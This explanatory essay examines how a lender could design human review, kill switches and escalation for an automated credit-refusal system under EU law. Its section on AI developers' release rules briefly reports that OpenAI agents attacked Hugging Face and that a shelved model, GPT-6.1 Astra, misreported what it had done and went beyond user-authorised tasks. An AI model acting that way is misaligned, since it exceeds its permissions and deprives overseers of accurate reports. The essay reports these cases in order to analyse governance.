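The business side's goal of an instant answer can also be relaxed. For the 5,000 refusals a day that are closest to the approval threshold, the software could tell the shopper that it can't approve the loan and that a person can decide by the next day. If one in five shoppers chose to wait, that would add 1,000 files a day for human review. But Salgado-Criado warns that a company can avoid announcing a decision it can't explain by asking for more documents instead, and the customer may never learn where her application stands. The lender should therefore include a deadline in its offer and state plainly that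 the software has not approved the loan.

Van Lamsweerde lists several ways to overcome an obstacle to a goal, including making a different person or machine responsible for it. If a shopper contests a refusal of credit and supplies a payslip showing that the software misread her income, the software could recheck the application and approve it. Only a person could confirm the refusal, so no one who objected would be refused by software alone. This would save reviewers' time, but it would also attract forged payslips, so the lender would need to check the documents and limit the amounts it lends this way.

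When a sample reveals a repeated error, the lender can correct past decisions by searching its records for all applications with the same error, rerunning them and contacting the people affected. This is the only option that reaches people who never complained. It works only if the software stored the data and model version behind each decision, which engineers have to build in before launch. The correction also comes too late for someone who needed the purchase that day.

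The speed dispute is closer to the train example. The lender wants to pay shops at once and never to pay out a wrongful loan, but these goals conflict from the time a fault starts until someone halts it. Holding payments for ten minutes weakens the promise to shops to keep the protection against wrongful loans. With an automatic limit on payments, software halts them if the analyst is slow to do so.

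### Three precedents for meeting a rule by other means

A lender that departs from the obvious reading of a rule will want to cite cases where regulators accepted a substitute. There are examples in payments, aviation and card security, but in each the substitute had to meet stricter conditions than its supporters may remember.

EU rules normally require payers to confirm their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets payment providers skip this check for low-risk remote payments if they can prove that their fraud rate is low. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type in that period. Providers with lower fraud rates may exempt larger payments.

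| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider that loses €10 to fraud in every €10,000 of card payments may therefore skip authentication for payments up to €100, but not up to €250. It must also screen each payment in real time for signs such as malware or unusual spending. Auditors examine the method and figures every year, and an external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. If its fraud rate rises above the maximum, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the maximum, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size.

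The exemption doesn't prove that regulators will accept statistics in place of a human check, because the person who authenticates is the payer confirming her own payment, and she isn't overseeing anyone's system. EU payment law also ensures that she bears no loss when her provider didn't require authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. A shopper whom the lender wrongly refuses has no comparable guarantee.

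Wrong refusals are also harder to count than fraud. Salgado-Criado points out that a recruiter can't easily tell whether a rejected candidate would have done well. Similarly, a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can partly find out by tracking repayments from people who were offered credit after a reviewer overturned their refusal.

The lender can still copy the rule that the exemption ends automatically. It could decide in advance that the software may no longer refuse borderline applicants by itself if reviewers overturn more than a set share of sampled refusals two months in a row.

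To receive a US type certificate, an aircraft design must comply with the airworthiness rules. Section 21.21 of the federal aviation regulations allows a design that doesn't literally comply with a provision if other factors compensate and give an equivalent level of safety. For example, one rule prescribes exit signs with red letters on an illuminated white background, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted signs with a pictogram of a running figure instead. Such signs are equivalent if passengers can find the exit as well as they could with the red letters.

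The manufacturer has to identify the provision it doesn't meet, describe the compensating features and explain why they are equivalent. The FAA, not the manufacturer, decides whether they are equivalent and records its reasoning in a memorandum. Cost is not part of the test.

The AI Act has no comparable procedure. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity through internal control, so if the lender built its software, it would be judging its own substitute measure. Articles 14(3) and 14(4) allow a choice of measures, so the lender may not need a formal finding of equivalence for its oversight. It would need such a finding to replace a fixed duty, but no regulator has the power to grant one. The lender can write a memorandum like the FAA's and have someone outside the team that built the system sign it, but that signature would not bind a regulator or a court.

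**Compensating controls.** PCI DSS is a private security standard for companies that handle payment cards, and the card companies enforce it through contracts. If a company can't meet a requirement as written because of a documented technical or business constraint, it may use a compensating control. The control must meet the original requirement's intent and rigour and give a similar level of defence. The company fills in a worksheet with the constraint, the remaining risk and how it tested the control. An assessor reviews this every year, and the company's bank or the card companies decide whether to accept the result.

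The standard accepts business constraints, so it is more lenient than the AI Act or Article 22 of the GDPR. But a compensating control must go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires, so a company can't use one compulsory measure to compensate for missing another. The same rule would stop the lender from using a kill switch, however good, to compensate for failing to review contested refusals, because Article 14 of the AI Act already requires a way to stop the system.

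### Whether the rule or the design should yield

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its human oversight works, and get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because a nominal human check helps to justify a faulty system.

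For the lender, this would mean not launching unless it can show that its reviewers catch errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

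Ordinary compliance work may not produce the evidence that Green wants. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the Act's requirements into controls, which examine procedures, safeguards and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that logs record the system's actions. They don't present the list as exhaustive, but a lender could pass all seven without finding out whether a reviewer notices mistakes.

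Salgado-Criado asks why oversight must be human if software does it better, and proposes deciding what oversight has to achieve before deciding who or what should do it. In his framework, a person who takes part in every decision is part of the system and needs an overseer too. He takes oversight to mean watching the whole process from outside, with the authority to change or halt it. His interviewees thought that nobody could check each of a hotel chain's many simultaneous pricing decisions, and that fast systems need automatic containment first and redesign afterwards.

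A small study supports his doubts about checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. That is just under 15 seconds an answer, about as long as 66 reviewers would have for each of the lender's 100,000 refusals. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Some also focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so the lender shouldn't let reviewers choose their own files.

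The argument for having people intervene rather than review every case is persuasive for Article 14 but much weaker for Article 22, which protects the individual applicant. Even Salgado-Criado's interviewees always made a person responsible for oversight, because someone had to answer for the results.

Green's standard also has difficulties. He wrote about public agencies, and a lender has no equivalent of a public vote. The alternative to automation is often a human loan officer, who also makes mistakes, so a fair test would compare the two. The standard is also circular, because the best evidence about oversight comes from running a system, which Green would not allow until that evidence exists.

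A limited launch would avoid most of this. If the lender started with 1% of its planned volume, the software would refuse 1,000 applications a day, and 28 reviewers could examine every refusal at ten minutes each. The software would still answer shoppers at once, and the reviewers would check its refusals afterwards without knowing which ones shoppers had contested. After thirty days, the lender could count how many of the 30,000 refusals the reviewers considered wrong, and how many of those shoppers had contested. It would then know how many wrong refusals it would miss by reviewing only contested ones.

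Both sides then compromise. Individuals keep the right to have a person reconsider a refusal, and the business accepts some loss of speed and volume so that they can use that right in practice. Other measures can replace the required human check of every decision, as long as the limited launch shows that they work.

### The lender's final design

Van Lamsweerde recommends writing a satisfaction argument for each goal, in the form

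R, E, D ⊢ G

which means that the requirements on the software (R), the expectations of people and other things outside it (E) and the facts about the setting (D) together guarantee the goal (G). Suppose the goal is that no wrongful loan is paid out. The software must hold each payment for ten minutes and freeze pending payments on command. The lender expects the analyst to notice a fault and give that command in time. The software can't enforce this expectation, and if the analyst takes half an hour, the argument fails although every line of code works. The lender should therefore spend most of its testing effort on what it expects of people.

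| Part of the design | What it is for | Evidence needed before full launch |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a human reviewer on every refusal | Wrong refusals that people contest | Trial shoppers find the link; reviewers catch planted errors |
| The offer of a person's decision in borderline cases | Applicants about whom the software is least certain | Shoppers understand the offer and get an answer by the next day |
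| A daily sample of 299 refusals | Repeated faults that nobody reports | Reviewers recognise the fault; engineers can list everyone affected |
| A cap on purchases, tied to the review queue | Reviews that become rushed | A rehearsal in which the queue grows quickly |
| A ten-minute hold and a €20,000 automatic limit | Wrongful payments | Timed drills, judged by the slowest halt |
| Separate switches for payments and refusals | Harm that continues during a halt | A test of each switch under a simulated fault |

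With some spare capacity, this takes about 108 reviewers and costs about 2.6 cents a purchase. For the last two rows, the engineers can use chaos engineering, deliberately introducing faults into a realistic copy of the system. Buscemi and colleagues include it among their robustness tests.

Whether the design gives equivalent protection depends on what the lender compares it with. Suppose 1,000 refusals a day are wrong, and reviewers with ten minutes per file correct 80% of the errors they see, while reviewers with 14 seconds correct 5%. If wrongly refused people are five times as likely as others to object, reviewers see 100 of the wrong refusals and correct 80. The same 66 people spread across all 100,000 refusals would correct 50. A full team of 2,778 would correct 800.

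On these assumptions, the design protects people better than the rushed universal review the lender could afford, but only a tenth as well as a properly staffed universal review. The lender shouldn't describe the design as equivalent to reviewing every refusal. Its legal defence is that, when the contract exception applies, Article 22 requires human intervention for people who ask for it, and the design provides that.

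The daily sample narrows the gap if the errors have a common cause. If one fault causes all 1,000 wrong refusals and reviewers recognise it 80% of the time, a sample of 299 has a 91% chance of revealing it on the first day. Once reviewers find the fault, the lender can reopen every affected application.

Several groups remain unprotected, and someone with the authority to accept residual risk has to see them listed:

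- People who are wrongly refused for a one-off reason and don't object, which could be about 900 a day in this example.
- People who needed the purchase immediately, such as the shopper with the broken fridge. A reversal three days later corrects the record but doesn't keep her food cold.
- People who receive loans they can't repay. They have no refusal to contest, and the €20,000 limit doesn't catch these loans. Adding approvals to the daily sample would help, but the damage may appear only when repayments fall due.
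- People whom the model disadvantages in ways that reviewers fail to correct, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.
- Shoppers who lose the credit option when the cap or a halt takes effect. Because the lender makes no decision about them, they have nothing to contest. If it always removes the option from the same shops first, the loss could fall repeatedly on the same towns or income groups.

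## Who has the final say

Someone at the lender has to read the list of people the design leaves unprotected and decide whether to launch anyway. People who argue about human review usually disagree about three questions at once: what the law requires, what engineers can build, and how much remaining harm is acceptable. Each question has a different party competent to answer it. A chief executive can decide how much remaining harm to accept, but has very little say over the other two questions.

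### Three questions in one dispute

The complaint that the kill switch is too slow involves a technical finding, a legal question and a question about residual risk. The technical finding is that the lender's analyst needs 330 seconds to halt the system, which anyone can check by timing it. The legal question is whether the word "effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act allows that delay. The risk question is whether to go live knowing that a fault could run for that long, with a ten-minute hold on payments as the main protection.

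Seniority can't settle the technical question. A chief executive can overrule the head of engineering on the launch date, but can't make a careful review take less than ten minutes. The best a company can do is have a competent person with no stake in the answer check the measurements.

The lender's lawyers can interpret the law, but the lender acts on their interpretation at its own risk. A regulator may interpret the law differently, and a court may disagree with both. Management should decide only how much residual risk to accept, because it controls the budget that could reduce that risk. Even then, it can choose only among options the law allows.

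Many companies have a form on which a manager accepts a known weakness in a product. A manager can use it to accept the risk of losing money on bad loans, but not to excuse a missing route to human intervention. Even if the chief executive signs, the lender still has a duty to provide that route, and the signed form proves that it knew the route was missing. The signature could increase a fine, because the GDPR requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set one. The shopper can't release the lender from the duty either. Her explicit consent can permit an automated decision, but she keeps the right to have a person reconsider it.

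A provider can't meet the legal requirements by promising to comply later. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a European standard on quality management for AI providers, explains in its draft text that a system must comply when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, as when a company starts using software it built itself. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a lender that launches a system in January without the stop function, planning to add it in spring, is in breach from January.

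The technical and risk questions are easy to confuse when the decision is a number. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, give the example of software that checks how much of a model's answer a reference source supports. At a threshold of 0.85, an answer with three of its four claims supported goes to a person for review, but if an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.70, the same answer passes without review. They call the choice of threshold an accountability decision as well as a technical one.

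Likewise, an engineer who sets the lender's flagging rule to send 5% of refusals to a reviewer has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that nobody will look at the other 95% unless the shopper objects or the sample includes them. Engineers should plot the curve relating false alarms to missed errors, and whoever has authority over residual risk should choose the point on it.

Companies often leave all this unstated. Chaturvedi and colleagues screened 4,512 records and included 122 studies, and found that writers on human oversight often fail to specify which person reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. For the lender's launch, the answers might look like this:

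| Question | Who prepares the answer | Who decides inside the lender | Who can overrule the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the law require? | The legal department | Management, at the lender's risk | Regulators, then the courts |
| What is technically possible? | Engineering, with test results | Nobody by rank; an independent reviewer checks the evidence | Anyone with better evidence, including a regulator |
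| Is the residual risk acceptable? | Compliance and risk staff | Senior management, within the law | Regulators, then the courts |

### Who answers inside the company

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with its principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. The controller here is the lending company as a whole, so it can't discharge this duty by assigning it to a department. The lender plans to use software to evaluate applicants on a large scale and to make significant decisions based on the results, so Article 35 requires it to assess the effects on them before it starts, including the risks and the measures that address them. Where appropriate, the lender must also seek the views of applicants or their representatives, which would involve people from outside the company.

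If the lender has a data protection officer, it must ask for her advice on this assessment. Article 39 gives her the tasks of advising and monitoring. Under Article 38, the lender may not instruct her how to do the job or dismiss her for doing it, and she reports directly to the highest level of management. These articles don't give her a veto, but the EU's data protection authorities recommend that a company record its reasons when it doesn't follow the officer's advice, so she can at least make an override visible.

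Giving the data protection officer the final say could compromise the independence that makes her an appealing choice. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a conflict of interests may exist if an officer's other duties have her determine the purposes and methods of processing. An officer who approved launches could end up monitoring her own decisions. She can instead advise the board in writing against a launch, and the board then has to answer her.

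Under the AI Act, the provider signs a declaration of conformity for each high-risk system and keeps it for ten years. The provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up this declaration. Article 17 also requires an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. A bank that builds its own system can largely satisfy Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in financial law, but it must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

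If the lender buys the software, the vendor signs. That signature doesn't cover what the lender does with the system, such as how many reviewers it hires, and it doesn't change the lender's duties as controller.

The Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, leaves that judgement to the provider, which must establish objective criteria for what it will accept. The draft, which could still change, specifies no acceptable levels. Its table of contents lists separate processes for setting criteria for individual and overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights.

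This approach is weak because a company that sets its own limit can set a generous one. A provider with no outside number to meet can also wait for the test results and then declare them acceptable. The lender can reduce that temptation by fixing its criteria before the limited launch. On the assumptions used earlier, the design leaves about 920 of 1,000 wrong refusals a day uncorrected, so if the lender had written down beforehand that it would accept 300, it would have to explain the difference.

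The draft also states that it concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and damage to property only where it affects those. It does not cover managing the risks that organisations themselves face. Most of the lender's kill switch calculations were about its own money. A fault that pays out €330,000 in unwanted loans may worry the finance director more than 920 uncorrected refusals do, but under this draft the refusals are the main item and belong first in a risk report.

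**Compliance and independent challenge.** EU rules on algorithmic trading are more specific about compliance staff than the AI Act is. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with the people who know the technical details. They must also have access to the kill function or be in direct contact, at all times, with those who do. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment. A lender could adopt all of these rules cheaply. Its compliance officer would then know whom to call during a fault, and the launch approval would record who gave it.

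American bank regulators call the check on the technical evidence "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for it in their 2011 guidance on model risk, which defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence. The wording is fifteen years old, so a bank should check which version its supervisor now applies.

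The three conditions are a good test of the lender's arrangements. An engineer from another team may be competent to check the reviewers' error rates, but she has poor incentives if her bonus depends on the launch. An outside consultant may have better incentives but no influence. NASA keeps a technical authority separate from its project managers for a similar reason.

All these provisions place responsibility on the company, and it should not shift to the reviewers or the analyst. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, distinguishes laws that treat the human overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator, or as an input in a supply chain, and argues that accountability differs in each case. The person who decides a contested refusal fits the description of a final decision-maker, and the analyst at the stop button fits that of a system operator, but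 neither chose the size of the team or the length of the hold. If reviewers miss errors because management gave them fourteen seconds a file, the person who approved that limit should be held accountable.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The hazards differ greatly from those in consumer credit, but the organisational problem is similar because specialists assess the risk and executives with a product to sell decide what to do about it.

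At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group assesses residual risk and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. When Delaware's attorney general cleared the company's restructuring in October 2025, one condition was that the committee could halt a release.

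OpenAI's rules have been changing since its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear whether the group considers every model or only those that someone refers to it.

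Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to risk reports, which then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. The Trust's trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both give approval when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk the company adds to what already exists.

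That stricter procedure sends the argument that "others are doing it anyway" to people outside management. This is sensible because the argument can justify nearly anything, which makes it the most open to abuse. But GovAI also points out that Anthropic can report the risk from the whole industry as unacceptably high and still go ahead.

An April revision gave the Trust new powers to request external review of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Its corporate power is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no disclosed power to dismiss the chief executive.

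| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal risk reviewers |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust where marginal risk is part of the case |
| Who can overrule them | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board, most of whose members the Trust elects |
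| Who can rewrite the rule | The company | The company |

In both companies the specialists advise and the executives decide, as with the lender's data protection officer. This keeps responsibility with the people who control the money. But executives can also reject good advice, which makes the bottom row of the table important.

### Whether the rules hold when they cost money

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did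 worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and that the cancellation came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

OpenAI made a commercial sacrifice by giving up an improvement that customers would have noticed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

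However, the case is hard to interpret as a test of the decision rule because the press accounts quote the head of safety without identifying who made the decision. The advisory group may have recommended against release and leadership agreed, or leadership may have had its own reasons after a summer of incidents and public scrutiny. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The episode shows that the company can turn down a release. A harder test would be a model that leadership wanted to release and the advisers opposed, at a time when the company had nothing else to sell.

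Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company then rewrote the policy completely, and the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which describes the rewrite as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

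Anthropic's announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026) presented the changes as reinforcing what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. One serious argument in the company's favor is that if a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues, the pause may do little except put the careless one ahead. A later revision clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit.

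Anthropic has used its freedom to pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted this. So the company with the weaker commitment voluntarily accepted a delay, but an outsider could not have relied on it to do so. A commitment is supposed to take the decision to pause away from whoever is in charge at the time, but one that the company can revise does this only until the company revises it.

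Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, which makes it harder to say no to a release. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release remains in place when the company misses a revenue target. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University likewise expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

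Even the Trust depends on others' consent. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to delay a model for a couple of months of testing, and suggests that founders and employees might combine to neutralise the trustees. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, which gives them a large financial interest in the outcome of such a dispute.

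The lender can learn from this when it writes its own launch conditions. In a bad quarter, the easiest way to stay within a limit on overturned refusals is to raise the limit. The board can always change the company's own policy, so the most reliable constraints are the ones the lender has no power to rewrite. For the limits it sets itself, the lender can make changes slow and visible, for instance by requiring a board vote, a written reason and a month's notice before a looser limit takes effect.

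### Regulators and courts

The data protection authority can overrule the lender under the GDPR, and a market surveillance authority can do so under the AI Act. For financial institutions, the AI Act normally gives the second role to the national financial supervisor, so the lender may face an authority that is already familiar with its finances.

A data protection authority can demand information from the lender and enter its premises. Before any processing begins, it can warn the lender that its plans are likely to infringe the law. After launch, it can order changes, restrict or ban the processing, and fine the lender up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the lender's assessment still shows a high risk, the lender must consult the authority before it starts processing. It can also seek the authority's view without waiting for a dispute.

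Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds a high-risk system in breach can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. At full volume, the lender could issue another 2.1 million refusals in 15 working days.

Article 82 goes further by covering systems that comply with the Act. If the authority finds that such a system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk. The authority can therefore overrule the provider's judgement that the residual risk is acceptable. The lender could meet every written requirement and apply its own criteria honestly, and its supervisor could still decide that 920 uncorrected refusals a day are too many.

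The two authorities decide separate questions. Even if the financial supervisor approves the stop function, the data protection authority can still object to how the lender handles contested refusals. The lender can't use one authority's approval as a defence against the other authority.

Developers of frontier AI have fewer outside decision-makers of this kind, and Amodei has called for more. According to Mathur, he wants legislation that would let regulators block commercial releases, and even internal training, when they consider the risks unacceptable. This would put his own industry under oversight close to what the lender already faces.

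Courts can overrule the authorities. The lender can challenge an order in court, and a shopper can sue the lender directly or challenge an authority's rejection of her complaint. In a companion ruling to the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that national courts must review such a rejection in full, so they need not defer to the authority's view.

The Court of Justice has the last word on what EU law means, and the national court applies that meaning to the facts. Judges depend on evidence for the technical question, so the lender's drills and planted errors matter greatly in litigation. Judges are less likely to tell the lender what error rate would be wise. They usually decide whether the law permits what the lender did, and leave the choice among lawful designs to the lender.

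### What happens when nobody agrees

A court ruling may take years, and the lender wants to launch in the spring. If the legal department and the engineers still disagree by then, the outcome depends on the default. If the product launches by default, its supporters can win by letting time run out, and if it doesn't, an opponent can block it by withholding a signature.

The usual advice is to narrow the system or delay its launch until the parties have resolved the dispute. When the legal duty is fixed, there is little choice, since the system has to comply from its first day. Delaying is easier to reverse than launching, because the lender can end a delay at any time but can't easily reopen refusals that have accumulated at 100,000 a day. This approach also rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, because they control the logs and the test budget. An outside critic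 or an applicant can't measure how often the reviewers miss an error.

There are also good arguments against delaying the launch, which safety specialists tend to pass over quickly. Delay harms customers too, because each day without the product the lender turns away 900,000 purchases that it would have approved, some of them by people who need a fridge. Someone who would have been wrongly refused gets no credit from this lender either way, so postponing the launch doesn't get her a loan. In the meantime, a competitor with worse safeguards may take the business, which is Anthropic's worry applied to lending. A rule that any objection stops the launch also gives every department a veto, even when its objection is mistaken.

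These arguments are persuasive when the dispute is about residual risk, but hardly at all when it is about a fixed duty, because Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't let a controller weigh one applicant's rights against another's convenience. They also don't account for people the software wrongly lends money to, who would have been better off without the product.

The default should therefore depend on which question remains open. If the parties disagree about a fixed duty, the lender should not launch the disputed part until it has a design that is lawful on either reading. If they disagree about a technical fact, a restricted launch is usually better than a delay, provided it is lawful, because it can produce the missing measurement. Residual risk shouldn't cause a deadlock, because the person with authority decides whether to sign. If nobody is willing to sign, the lender should not launch.

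The default could let someone block a design without explaining why, or by saying only that "Legal isn't comfortable." To prevent this, the lender can require anyone who objects to state in writing which requirement they think the design breaches and what evidence would change their mind.

How the lender narrows the system also matters. Suppose it has promised to leave no more than 300 wrong refusals a day uncorrected. It could meet that limit by cutting volume to about 326,000 purchases a day. Fewer people would be harmed, but the system would be no fairer to the shoppers it still decides about, because each refused shopper would be as likely as before to suffer an uncorrected error.

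Adding reviewers to a smaller launch improves both. At a tenth of the planned volume, the software would refuse 10,000 applications a day, and 278 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each for about €66,700 a day. If the lender earns €2 on each approved purchase, as assumed earlier, it would take in €180,000 a day before its other costs. The business side may dislike spending over a third of that on review, but it would have a product on sale, and the legal department would have much less to object to.

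Regulators have forced both short interruptions and long ones. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later with clearer information for users, a way to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The ban led to a redesign because the parties could agree on changes that engineers could make quickly.

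Austria's public employment service planned to introduce software across the country in January 2021 that would sort job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. The grouping would influence the help they received, but the service said its counsellors would keep the final decision. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the system, starting on the planned launch date, unless the service had a proper legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December.

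In 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the 2020 judgment, which had accepted the employment service's argument that a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice had decided the SCHUFA case two weeks earlier, and the Austrian judges held that the lower court had to establish how far the software's result determined what the counsellors did. An organisation that had based its whole design on the 2020 judgment would have had to start collecting evidence about its counsellors in 2023, with the system already running.

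## How escalation should run before launch

Each of the lender's questions now has someone to answer it, but a colleague must send any dispute up to that person while engineers can still change the design. Escalation means passing an unresolved dispute to a person or body with more authority, under set conditions and time limits. Without those conditions and limits, the dispute may go to whichever manager is free, who may hear only one side.

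### Triggers, file and deadlines

According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a law firm's guide to AI systems that act on their own, a company's governance framework should specify what triggers a formal review or escalation. Four triggers would cover most of the lender's disputes before launch:

- Someone objects in writing that the design breaches a requirement.
- An engineer claims that the lender can't meet a requirement, or can meet only part of it.
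- A test misses a limit that the lender set in advance, such as halting the system within the ten-minute hold.
- Someone asks to loosen one of the lender's own limits.

Claims of infeasibility belong on the list because they can otherwise sit in a design document as assumptions that nobody examines.

Anyone who works on the system, including contract reviewers and the vendor's engineers, should be able to start an escalation without a manager's permission. Applicants don't work for the lender, so one named person should object on their behalf and pass on complaints from consumer groups.

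The two sides then write a single file together. For the lender's disputes it might contain the following:

| Part of the file | Volume dispute | Speed dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement, word for word | Article 22 of the GDPR: the right to "obtain human intervention" | Article 14 of the AI Act: people can "effectively" oversee the system and stop it in a safe state |
| Measurements, and who made them | 100,000 refusals a day; ten minutes for a careful review; a contest rate of 2%, which is a guess | Nine drills of 330 seconds and one of half an hour |
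| Options tried | Reviewing every refusal takes 2,778 people; reviewing only flagged ones misses confident errors | A faster button saves 29 seconds; a ten-minute hold covers nine drills out of ten |
| Residual risk | About 900 wrong refusals a day that nobody contests | Refusals that go out before the halt |
| Dissent | The data protection officer's, in her own words | The night-shift analyst's, in his |

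The exact wording of the legal requirement matters because a summary can easily drop a qualifier such as "as appropriate and proportionate", and the dispute may depend on that qualifier. People who disagree should write their own entries, since a colleague who thinks an objection is wrong will probably summarise it badly.

The lender might give the team leads five days to settle a dispute, the department heads seven, the chief executive seven and the board fourteen, or 33 days in total. Each level may pause its deadline once to obtain a specified measurement by a specified date. If a level misses its deadline, the dispute moves to the next level automatically, and the lack of a response never counts as approval.

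In the meantime, engineers can keep building the system and testing it on invented applications. They can't launch the disputed part, and nobody may take a step that makes one answer much more expensive than the other. For example, if the sales team signed contracts promising shops their money within a minute, it would settle the dispute over the hold before anyone with authority had looked at it.

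### NASA's technical authority

NASA has one of the most fully documented procedures of this kind. It grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and all seven astronauts died on re-entry. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, recalls that his research on the accident found a culture in which technical experts struggled to express dissent and share bad news. In *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA acknowledges accidents in which people had technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard.

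The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard centre, the board also wanted headquarters to fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. A manager responsible for the launch date has a reason to waive a requirement that could delay the launch.

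NASA first appointed individual engineers as "warrant holders", following the example of a Navy submarine safety programme. It later replaced them with two parallel lines of authority, both starting with NASA's Administrator. In one, programme and project managers control the budget and schedule. The other, called technical authority, covers engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. At Goddard, the engineering line runs from NASA's chief engineer through Goddard's director to the lead systems engineer on each project.

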